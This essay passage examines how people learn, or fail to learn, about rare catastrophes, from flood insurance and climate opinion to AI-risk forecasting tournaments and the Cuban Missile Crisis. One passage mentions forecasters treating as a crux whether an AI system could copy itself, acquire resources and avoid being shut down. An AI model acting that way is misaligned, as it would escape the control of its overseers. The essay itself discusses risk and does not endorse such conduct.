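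The sampling problem gets worse as the event gets rarer. If a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each year, about 61% of people will go fifty years without seeing it. If the chance is 0.1%, about 95% will. With an ordinary disaster, the minority who experience it can tell everyone else, and may well exaggerate the danger. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never struck and would leave no survivors, so someone who judges by experience alone will treat the risk as zero.

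Fifty years without a catastrophe are some evidence against a high annual risk but, like the 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war, they barely help distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. That difference matters a great deal over centuries, and people can learn it only from a description of how the catastrophe could happen and an argument about its likelihood. Descriptions can mislead in the opposite direction, because readers may give a rare outcome more weight than its probability warrants. A stated probability also may not outweigh a lifetime without catastrophe, since the hurricane participants let one lucky escape influence them even with the odds in front of them.

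### Disasters people can remember

When people lack a count of outcomes, they often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This habit, called availability, is behind Wiener's unavailability heuristic. In Yudkowsky's example, more English words have R as their third letter than begin with it, but most people think the opposite because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". People also misjudge causes of death. In 1978 research by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, they judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely tracked each paper's coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match.

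Living through a disaster often makes people more careful, as the availability heuristic would predict, but they prepare for the disaster they remember. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Yudkowsky quotes, wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They saw the worst recent flood as the largest one worth worrying about. Yudkowsky concludes that small disasters limit how large a disaster people imagine, when they could have served as a hint that larger ones were possible.

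Protection from small disasters can make matters worse. Research from 1978, which Yudkowsky cites, found that dams and levees made floods rarer but apparently gave people a false sense of security. People took fewer precautions, and the floods that still occurred were so much more destructive that average yearly damage rose. This gives some support to Wildavsky's view that a society needs errors to learn from. But frequent small floods would not necessarily have prepared anyone for a very large one, because people who know only minor floods treat those as the worst that can happen.

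Hindsight distorts the lesson further, because an event seems more predictable once people know it has happened. In an experiment modelled on a real lawsuit, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people to judge a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause a flood. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to require precautions. Among those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% called the city negligent. A third group were explicitly told to avoid hindsight, and 56% of them still called it negligent.

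Yudkowsky thinks people draw overly specific lessons from disasters because a disaster looks obvious afterwards, and the remedy then seems to be to block the particular route it took. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft. The more general lesson was to prepare for attacks that nobody had anticipated, which is harder to turn into a rule. His explanation is plausible, but officials may also choose narrow measures because they are cheap and easy to announce.

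### How long the lesson of a flood lasts

Flood insurance is a good test of what people learn from disasters because it costs money and people must decide each year whether to renew it. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) tracked insurance purchases in communities across the United States. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to its old level after about nine years. The increase was about a third as large in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, so some people learned from news of a nearby disaster.

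A resident who remembered every flood would not behave this way. Suppose a town had two floods in fifty years, which suggests a 4% chance each year. A third flood the following year raises the estimate to 3/51, or about 6%, and after nine dry years it is still 3/60, or 5%. A resident who counts only the past nine years would raise their estimate from zero to 1/9, or about 11%, and return to zero after the nine dry years. Gallagher found that the insurance data best fit a model in which people update their beliefs sensibly but forget older floods or never knew about them, perhaps because they are new to the town.

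Part of the jump may reflect federal rules rather than changed beliefs, since some recipients of disaster aid are required to insure their homes against floods. Either way, the danger remained when the extra policies lapsed. Nine years is short compared with the interval between very large disasters, so much of what a community learns from one is likely to fade long before the next.

### Does extreme weather change beliefs about climate change?

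A flood or a fire can at most be one sign of climate change, and people who live through one have to connect it with a process they cannot see directly. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on whether people make this connection. It found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme weather on opinion. The papers were hard to compare because they measured weather and opinion in so many different ways.

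Many researchers ask people whether their weather has been unusual. Those who already believe in climate change may be more likely to say yes, in which case their belief shapes the experience they report, rather than the reverse. Researchers can avoid this problem by using weather station records or by studying events whose place and date anyone can check.

Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) used California's wildfires in this way, but measured votes instead of survey answers. Support for costly environmental ballot measures rose by five to six percentage points among people living within five kilometres of a recent fire, and the effect was close to zero beyond fifteen kilometres. Nearly all of the increase came from areas that vote Democratic, and the fires had almost no effect in strongly Republican areas. People of both parties faced the smoke and evacuations, but Democrats were much more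 likely to believe beforehand that climate change was real and made fires worse. The fires seem to have increased support for costly action mainly among people who already accepted the argument, and to have changed few minds among those who rejected it.

A much larger survey had similar results. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025) combined answers from about 72,000 people in 68 countries with data on the extreme weather where they lived. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies, but the belief that climate change had affected such weather did. This is a correlation, and people who favour climate policies for other reasons may also be quicker to blame the weather on climate change. But if experience were persuasive by itself, people with more exposure to extreme weather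 should have been more supportive of climate policies, and for most kinds of weather they were not.

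## Can arguments, forecasts or films change minds about catastrophe?

Nobody can learn the odds of an existential catastrophe by observing how often one happens, so people have to rely on somebody else's estimate, usually from an expert whose work they can't check. Economic theory gives a reason they might not believe the expert, even if she is right and sincere.

### Why listeners may ignore a sincere expert

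In *Cassandra's Curse*, the economist Colo (2022) uses a model to try to explain why the public responds so little to scientific forecasts of rare events. Colo named the model after Cassandra, who foresaw the fall of Troy in Greek myth, though nobody believed her. Colo and Pommey (2026) developed it further in *Communication Failure*.

In the model, each contributor to a shared harm, such as a country that emits greenhouse gases, gains from its own emissions, but total emissions harm everyone. An expert knows how severe the harm is, while the others have only a rough expectation. She makes a public statement, and then each contributor decides how much to emit.

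1. Each contributor weighs their own gain against the harm to themselves, and leaves out the harm to the others.
2. The expert cares about everyone equally, so she counts n times as much harm as any single contributor does.
3. She would therefore like each of them to act as if the harm to themselves were n times as large as it is.
4. If they believed whatever she told them, she could bring this about by exaggerating.
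5. They know this, so they disregard her statement and act on what they believed before.

Suppose there are six contributors and the severity could be anything from 1 to 10, with every value equally likely, so people expect 5.5. The expert promises only to say whether the harm is "mild" (below 2) or "severe" (above 2). Listeners who trusted her would expect 1.5 on hearing "mild" and 6 on hearing "severe". But if she found a severity of 1.9, she would want them to act as if it were 6 × 1.9 = 11.4, so she would call it "severe". The same thing happens wherever she draws the line, so listeners learn nothing from what she says.

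In general, Colo and Pommey prove that with n contributors, no information passes if the harm people expect on average is no greater than n times the mildest harm they think possible. In the example this means 5.5 ≤ n × 1, which holds for six or more contributors. (The proof also needs two technical conditions on the shape of the probabilities and of the harm, which the example meets.) With less uncertainty, fewer contributors are enough to block information. If everyone already knew that the severity lay between 5 and 10, the average would be 7.5 and two contributors would be enough. Colo and Pommey conclude that experts who openly admit how uncertain they are may be believed more easily.

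The result assumes that listeners cannot verify anything the expert tells them, that she faces no penalty for lying, and that she speaks alone or with colleagues who agree on a message. It also assumes that listeners are rational, self-interested and aware of what she wants. Finally, the mildest possible harm must be greater than zero, which matters for existential risks because many people think such a danger may turn out to be practically harmless. If the mildest harm in the example were 0.01, it would take about 500 contributors to stop all communication. With 100 contributors, listeners might still believe the expert about whether the harm was below about 0.05, but not about how bad it was above that level.

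The problem disappears when listeners can check the evidence themselves, because exaggerating no longer works. Colo and Pommey think their model best fits climate science in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the case rested on computer models and ancient ice, and scientists expected the warming to become evident only around 2000. Thermometer readings could later confirm the computer models' predictions. With an existential catastrophe, people can hope to check only the early steps in the argument. A smaller audience also helps, so an expert may have more success with a few governments than with the general public. Reputation may help too, although Colo and Pommey's model does not include it.

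In the model, listeners ignore scientists whom they suspect of having a motive to mislead, even if the scientists are honest, as Colo and Pommey believe they are. Colo and Pommey cite experiments by the political scientist Arthur Lupia in which people believed a speaker who seemed knowledgeable and seemed to share their interests, and party loyalty made no further difference. But the model's prediction that people will ignore the expert completely is too strong, because people sometimes change their estimates after hearing arguments they cannot verify. Several groups of researchers have measured by how much.

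### What months of debate changed

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

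The typical expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the typical superforecaster put it at 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups were proportionally further apart on human extinction caused by AI, at 3% and 0.38%. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although they had months to argue and could earn money by being persuasive.

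The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study on AI alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together in April and May 2023 to find out why. The concerned camp consisted of specialists, and the sceptical camp was mostly superforecasters. At the end, the concerned camp put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither camp had moved substantially towards the other.

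The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one.

Two people can revise their estimates in the same direction after the same discovery and disagree more than before. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. If an evaluator found a dangerous ability, the concerned forecaster would go up to 30% and the sceptic to 1%. The sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to 29. If the evaluator didn't find the ability, the concerned forecaster would go down to 15%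 and the sceptic to almost nothing, narrowing the gap to about 15 points.

The sceptics and the concerned camp disagreed less about longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years. The sceptics' typical estimate was 30%, and the concerned camp's 40%, for a broad set of bad outcomes over that period that included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. Much of the dispute was thus about speed, as the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that people would have time to respond.

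That assumption has implications people can check. A follow-up in September 2025 compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened, and both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems achieved. This counts against the sceptics' view of the pace of change, but it doesn't show whether fast progress leads to extinction.

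### A book talk at Harvard

Some members of a general audience changed their views much more in one evening than the forecasters had in months. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models trained on human writing might understand human values better than other kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

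Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the results of identical surveys given at the start and end of the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. At the end, 29 respondents chose a higher range than they had at the start, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

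| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all before. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, partly because the answers came in wide ranges and the middle person moved from one range to the next. People also became somewhat more confident in their answers, and the newcomers' confidence grew most. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

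This audience was far from typical. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. People who had no interest in the subject or thought the title absurd probably stayed at home. Those who came may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares was one of the two people who reported the results. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted even a week. A stronger test would randomly assign people to hear the case for the danger, the case against it or an unrelated talk, and question them again months later.

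The differences between the four groups are more informative than the overall rise, because all four attended the same event, and newcomers and experts started from similar estimates. People who already knew the arguments had little new to learn, so it is unsurprising that their estimates moved less than the newcomers' did. The slight fall in the experts' estimates is based on two people and may mean nothing.

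*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI specialists, found that many of them knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. Reading more might make them worry more, and the Harvard newcomers give this some support. But the pattern could also arise because specialists who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, while those who find the idea implausible have little reason to. The superforecasters spent months with the arguments and stayed sceptical, so exposure to the arguments does not always raise concern.

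### *The Day After*

Films let people experience an imagined disaster vicariously. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri during and after a nuclear war. About 100 million people watched. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* that both sides in the nuclear weapons debate expected the film to have a large effect. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons organized viewing parties and rallies, and conservatives warned of ignorant public hysteria. Physicians cleared their schedules for distressed viewers, but the telephone hotlines received few calls.

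So many psychologists and political scientists studied the film's audience that the film became the largest single source of evidence in Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). The effects she describes vary widely depending on what researchers measured.

The largest increase was in how often people reported thinking about nuclear war. It occurred among viewers and non-viewers alike, so the weeks of news coverage and argument probably caused much of it. The effect faded after several weeks.

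Studies by Feldman and Sigelman and by Oskamp and colleagues found that people also became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care and food supplies in a nuclear war, and about their own chances of survival and the prospect of rebuilding the country. Young people and those with little political experience were especially likely to say they had learned a lot.

More than a dozen studies, with samples ranging from school classes to the whole country, found no effect on support for arms control or related policy preferences. This was partly because 77% of Americans already favoured a freeze that both superpowers would observe, which left little room for change. Fiske also cites an older study of a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1970, that film made people more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but it did not change their policy preferences either.

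The studies disagree about some of the effects. According to Fiske, the film did not change how likely people thought nuclear war was, or their sense that they could do anything about it. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found changes in both (*Fallout From The Day After*, 1989). People felt less able to help prevent a war, but more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities. Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, shortly before and shortly after the film, and found no change in views on weapons or war (*Before and after the day after*, 1986).

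The dates of the first interviews may explain part of this difference. By the evening of the broadcast, people had already heard weeks of argument about the film, so a survey that began that evening could measure only what the film added. Schofield and Pavelchak started early enough to measure some of the publicity's effect. Their results may reflect the national controversy more than the film, and other news in those two weeks could also have contributed.

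Surprisingly, the one change Crossen and colleagues found was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose policies the film's admirers had hoped it would discredit. His Secretary of State, George Shultz, had argued on ABC straight after the broadcast that the film showed why the country needed its policy of deterrence. The film showed that nuclear war would be terrible, which nearly everyone accepted, but not how to prevent one, so people could fit it to whatever policy they already preferred. Overpeck describes a news programme that interviewed two families about the film, one for disarmament and one for deterrence. Both agreed that the film opposed deterrence, but the family for disarmament praised it for that, while the other called it propaganda.

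Few people took any action. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Overpeck writes that the White House needed a day to count its calls, but Fiske's sources saw no flood of calls or letters to the government. Some viewers called antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. Reagan later wrote that the film had left him "greatly depressed", although Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

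### Nuclear winter as a public argument

Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan gave Americans a new scientific reason to fear nuclear war. Sagan and four colleagues calculated that dust and the smoke from burning cities would block so much sunlight that crops would freeze far from any explosion. They called this nuclear winter. In their main scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives, land temperatures would fall to about −25°C.

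The argument for nuclear winter drew on things that people had observed or inferred, although no one had seen a nuclear winter. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, traces it to 1971, when a spacecraft reached Mars during a planet-wide dust storm and its instruments recorded a warmer atmosphere and a colder surface than usual. In 1980 scientists proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. Two years later Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much smoke the fires of a nuclear war would produce. Sagan's team then combined these findings.

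Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine with 80 million readers, before a scientific journal had published them. He held a conference the next day and hired a public relations firm to spread the news. This brought the argument to far more people than a journal would have, but it also put him in the position of Colo's expert. He openly wanted fewer weapons, and readers who suspected him of exaggerating could not check his calculations, at least until other scientists had examined the work.

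Polls give little sign that either Sagan's article or the film made the public more afraid. Powell finds that Americans' sense that a nuclear war was close peaked in 1982 and was already falling in the autumn of 1983. At the peak, military spending was rising, leaders were making hostile speeches, and officials were assuring people that they could survive a nuclear war by digging shelters. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Hundreds of thousands marched in New York in June 1982, more than a year before Sagan's article appeared.

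Fear might have fallen faster without the article and the film. The polls also measured how likely people thought a war was, while Sagan and the filmmakers mainly described how bad one would be. A reader could accept everything about nuclear winter and reasonably conclude that leaders would now be more careful. Powell also connects the public's response to more immediate worries, such as unemployment and the economy.

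### Who moves, and for how long

The Harvard newcomers and the inexperienced viewers of *The Day After* were meeting much of the material for the first time. At Harvard, the newcomers were the most likely to change their answers, although most of the people who did so were not newcomers. An hour of argument raised the newcomers' estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while the estimates of those who already knew the subject well rose by 3 points or less, or fell slightly. Months of debate barely moved forecasters with firm views. Nobody knows whether the newcomers kept their new estimates. The extra attention that followed *The Day After* was gone within weeks, whereas in Gallagher's data the extra insurance policies after a flood took about nine years to disappear.

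How worried people become is also a poor guide to what they do. Powell cites a study of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984, in which Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman separated two attitudes that others had treated as a single nuclear anxiety. Students with "nuclear concern" often worried about the risk of war, and they took more interest in government and were more inclined to take part in politics. Those with "nuclear despair" thought annihilation likely and humanity unlikely to survive, and they tended to withdraw. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a frightening message could produce either. Sagan seems to have seen this difficulty. His *Parade* article ran beside a box headed "Something you can do", with an appeal for readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell notes how small this remedy looks next to the catastrophe the article describes.

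Fiske's comparison of activists with other citizens points to the same conclusion. Antinuclear activists held opinions only somewhat stronger than the average American's. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, picturing it in concrete detail and believing that people acting together could prevent it. *The Day After* gave viewers concrete images of nuclear war, but Schofield and Pavelchak's evidence suggests that it weakened their belief that they could do anything about it.

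Surveys of average opinion could still miss an important effect. If the film had turned one viewer in 10,000 into a committed campaigner, it would have added 10,000 campaigners to the movement, but a poll of a thousand people would almost certainly have missed them all.

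## What did the Cuban Missile Crisis teach leaders and the public?

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the most studied nuclear close call, and people have drawn nearly opposite lessons from it. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned from spy-plane photographs that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October he announced this on television, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and declared a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

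### What the leaders did not know

Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that Kennedy's military advisers kept pressing for a full-scale invasion of Cuba. Neither he nor they knew that the Soviet troops there already had battlefield nuclear warheads. A Soviet general disclosed this only in 1992, at a conference in Havana. Dobbs (2008) adds in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Soviet forces had plans to use such weapons against the American naval base at Guantánamo.

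Vasily Arkhipov, an officer aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, reportedly prevented it from launching a nuclear weapon. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, the US Navy was dropping depth charges to make the submarine surface, and two of his colleagues mistook this for an all-out attack. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and the story became widely known only around 2002.

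On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Far East for ninety minutes. Khrushchev told Kennedy that such a flight could push the Soviet Union to "a fateful step". Dobbs spent three years requesting records of the flight from the US Air Force and received none. The official history of the pilot's unit calls his mission completely successful and doesn't mention that he flew over Soviet territory.

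Dobbs found that Khrushchev had turned his missile ships around more than a day before they supposedly met American warships at sea on 24 October. The most famous scene of the crisis, in which the two sides were "eyeball to eyeball" until the Soviets blinked, therefore never took place. Detailed American documents reached scholars only in the late 1980s, and the Soviet and Cuban versions followed in the 1990s. So for about 25 years, anyone who wanted to learn from the crisis had to rely mainly on journalists and memoirists close to Kennedy.

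### What changed, and what had been proposed before

Two agreements followed within a year. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. During the crisis their messages had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had broadcast his final acceptance on the radio to save time. In August the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

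Both the hotline and the test ban had been proposed before the crisis. American disarmament proposals of April 1962 had asked for rapid communication between heads of government. In 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to nuclear testing after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Formal negotiations on a test ban began in 1958. In August 1962, less than two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered a draft treaty that would have banned the same kinds of test as the one they signed a year later, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

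The arguments for both measures therefore came first, and the crisis seems to have made leaders readier to act on them. The crisis was probably not the only cause. The public had worried about nuclear fallout for years, and the Soviet Union's worsening relations with China gave Khrushchev another reason to seek better relations with the West. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, dates the open break with China to around 1963 and suggests that the Cold War, or an important phase of it, ended with the test ban.

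The arms race continued after the crisis. The United States had about 25,500 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 31,000 at its peak in 1967. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 to around 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders had been forced to back down while far behind, and part of that growth may reflect the lesson they drew from it. Both countries also carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than before it, by moving them underground. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Both were still developing their arsenals, which is a simpler explanation for their refusal than their not having been at the brink in 1962.

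Washington and Moscow have kept the hotline through several changes of equipment, and the treaty greatly reduced fallout. But neither agreement reduced the number of weapons or took away either side's ability to start a nuclear war within minutes.

### Must leaders be frightened before they learn?

The political scientist Michael Cohen believes that the crisis changed Khrushchev because it frightened him. In *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015), he argues that leaders of new nuclear powers who want to change the order around them become cautious only after they personally expect nuclear war within hours or days. He thinks that knowing how such a war might start and reading about earlier crises are not enough. He developed the argument in his book *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017).

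His account of how they learn has several steps.

1. A leader who acquires nuclear weapons hopes that they will help him win territory or concessions.
2. His first threats go unpunished, so he concludes that making them is safe. NIICE's *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, a review of the book, explains that Cohen attributes this step to availability, because the successes come easily to mind.
3. He pushes further until his opponent resists, and the two of them are in a nuclear crisis.
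4. He comes to fear that nuclear war is imminent, but believes he still has some control over whether it happens.
5. The fear makes him less willing to take risks, and he afterwards avoids any policy that seems likely to bring him back to the brink.

Cohen relies on laboratory research for the last two steps. People who had looked at frightening images, such as snakes or the attacks of September 11, accepted less risk in later choices than people who had not. He says fear has little effect on people who believe they cannot control its source, since caution would not save them. He therefore advised that if Iran ever built a nuclear bomb, the United States should not threaten it with invasion, because a leader who thought his regime was finished anyway would have no reason for restraint.

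Cohen's main example is Khrushchev. By 1959 the Soviet Union could reliably hit the United States with nuclear missiles, and Khrushchev issued threats over Berlin without, in Cohen's view, fearing imminent war. That changed after Kennedy announced the blockade. Khrushchev told his colleagues that they had "started out and then got afraid", and in December he said that of course he had been scared. He did not try to return the missiles to Cuba, stopped pressing his demands over West Berlin and offered concessions in the stalled test ban negotiations.

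Mao Zedong's China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. In March 1969, after aggressive Soviet patrols, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet soldiers on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and Mao began to fear a nuclear attack. He warned that a single atomic bomb could kill many of the officials in Beijing, and China's top leaders left the city. In October, Mao suspected that a plane due to bring Soviet negotiators was an ambush, so Chinese missile forces went on their highest alert. The two countries then agreed on measures to prevent further clashes, and China did not use force against the Soviet Union again.

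The third leader is Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan, which has had nuclear weapons since about 1990. Deaths in the conflict over Kashmir, which Pakistan and India both claim, rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001. The two countries fought the Kargil War in 1999. In May 2002, after militants killed 30 civilians in Jammu, India threatened to invade. Musharraf responded with missile tests and nuclear threats, and by the end of the month he was hardly sleeping. He later turned to secret talks that may have come close to settling the dispute, and by 2012 deaths in Kashmir had fallen almost to their pre-1990 level.

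### How well the fear thesis holds up

Cohen considers several other explanations for why these leaders became more careful. Stronger defences could not have stopped Khrushchev from making another demand over Berlin or Pakistan from sending fighters back into the mountains, and the overall balance of power hardly changed. Having nuclear weapons cannot by itself explain the change, because these leaders had them both when they were reckless and when they were careful. Khrushchev and Mao had not been acting out of political weakness at home, since both were at the height of their power.

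He does not rule out that the leaders learned from information and would have done so without fear. Before October 1962 Khrushchev could only guess how Kennedy would respond to missiles in Cuba, and afterwards he knew. That knowledge would have made even a perfectly calm leader hesitate to try it again. Fear and new information arrive together in a crisis, so it is very hard to tell from the historical record which changed the policy.

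Cohen has a similar difficulty with Pakistan, where American pressure after September 11 coincided with Musharraf's fear. He admits that the two are hard to separate, but argues that the pressure failed because Pakistan handed no militants over to India and later released many of those it had arrested. But if Musharraf kept protecting militants after May 2002, fear had also changed his policy less than Cohen's account suggests.

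The evidence that these leaders felt fear is also uneven. Khrushchev made his remark in December, after a humiliating retreat, when it suited him to say that his fear had helped save the world. Cohen's evidence for Musharraf's fear comes partly from Pakistani newspapers, which covered the crisis in the last week of May about eight times as heavily as the attack on India's parliament the previous December. This coverage measures journalists' attention and is only indirect evidence of Musharraf's state of mind.

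Three leaders are a small sample, though the book adds short studies of Kennedy, Nixon and India's prime minister Atal Vajpayee. Cohen himself is unsure whether fear influenced the earliest nuclear powers at all, including the United States and Britain. The years after a dangerous peak are also usually calmer, whatever the cause.

Kennedy's behaviour supports parts of both views. Dobbs writes that Kennedy distrusted his generals' assurances because of what he had seen as a naval officer in the Second World War and because of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba he had approved in 1961. He had learned this distrust from experience, though not from experience of a nuclear crisis. He had also recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe's governments blundered into war in 1914, and told his brother Robert that he did not want anyone to write a similar book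 about October 1962. Reading apparently helped him during the crisis, though it had not been enough to keep him out of it.

Fighting between India and Pakistan has since provided a harder test. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May it fired missiles at targets inside Pakistan. For four days the two countries attacked each other's military bases and other targets with aircraft, drones and missiles, then agreed to a ceasefire.

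Cohen could reply that different people were in charge by then, and that his thesis mainly concerns a new nuclear power trying to overturn the existing order. But he also expected frightened leaders' successors to show similar restraint, since many would have shared their fear. By 2025 that restraint had not lasted. The new leaders may also have learned from more recent crises. India sent soldiers across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016 and bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and neither attack led to nuclear war. Limited strikes look safe to someone who sees these as resilient near misses. The quick ceasefire may mean that fear restrained both governments again, but little public evidence shows how close to nuclear war they thought they were.

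If Cohen is right, learning in this way is extremely dangerous. If ten leaders each needed their own crisis, and each crisis carried the one-in-a-hundred risk of nuclear war that Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy gave for Cuba, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 10%. At one in three, the lower end of Kennedy's own estimate, the chance would be 98%. Cohen could study only leaders whose crises ended peacefully, because every such crisis so far has.

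McDermott (2026) argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that many leaders of new nuclear powers face few checks from institutions or public opinion, so their personal biases have more influence on policy. Overconfidence is one of the four biases she discusses. The supreme power that allowed frightened leaders to change course quickly in Cohen's cases would also allow an overconfident leader to keep going.

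### The lesson that crises can be managed

Kennedy's admirers drew the more comfortable lesson that a skilful government can raise the pressure on an opponent step by step and stop before it loses control of events. In 1965 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in the Kennedy White House, praised the president's handling of the crisis as "so brilliantly controlled, so matchlessly calibrated".

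In a 1980s essay that Dobbs discusses, the military historian Eliot Cohen (a different Cohen) blamed this belief for later disasters, above all the Vietnam War. Advisers such as Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came out of the crisis convinced that they could handle a military confrontation with little help from the military. In Vietnam they used bombing to signal American resolve, as Kennedy had used the blockade, and President Johnson picked some of the targets himself. North Vietnam matched each escalation with its own.

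Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara, supported this account in his memoirs. He wrote that the lessons of the missile crisis had "deeply influenced" the architects of the war, who could not believe that such a small country would stand up to American power after Moscow had backed down. Clifford knew these men well, but he had turned against the war while in office and was writing more than twenty years later. The United States had other reasons to fight in Vietnam, including a much older commitment to containing communism, so overconfidence from Cuba explains the choice of gradual bombing better than it explains the decision to go to war.

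The leaders who applied the lesson were also wrong about what had worked. Kennedy had told only a handful of advisers that he would give up the missiles in Turkey, and Johnson, then his vice president, was not one of them, so he could believe that firmness alone had made Khrushchev yield. Forty years after the crisis, President George W. Bush cited Kennedy when he argued for confronting Iraq. As Dobbs points out, Bush did not mention that Kennedy had resisted advisers who wanted a military strike.

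Historians have since moved away from Schlesinger's version. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes a shift from seeing the crisis as an American victory won through brilliant management to seeing it as a dangerous draw, reached through last-minute compromise and good luck. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the crisis, credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck". Luck and skill could both have mattered. Dobbs thinks the greatest dangers came from events neither leader controlled, but also that the crisis might have ended very differently under another president.

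What the next leader should expect depends on how much of the outcome was luck. A president as careful as Kennedy could expect to survive a similar crisis if Kennedy's skill made escalation unlikely, but the same care might fail if the outcome depended on Arkhipov being aboard the B-59. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that scholars and officials have not taken the possibility of luck seriously enough, and that confidence in the ability to control nuclear crises is itself dangerous. He worries about this more now that the last senior witnesses of 1962 have died.

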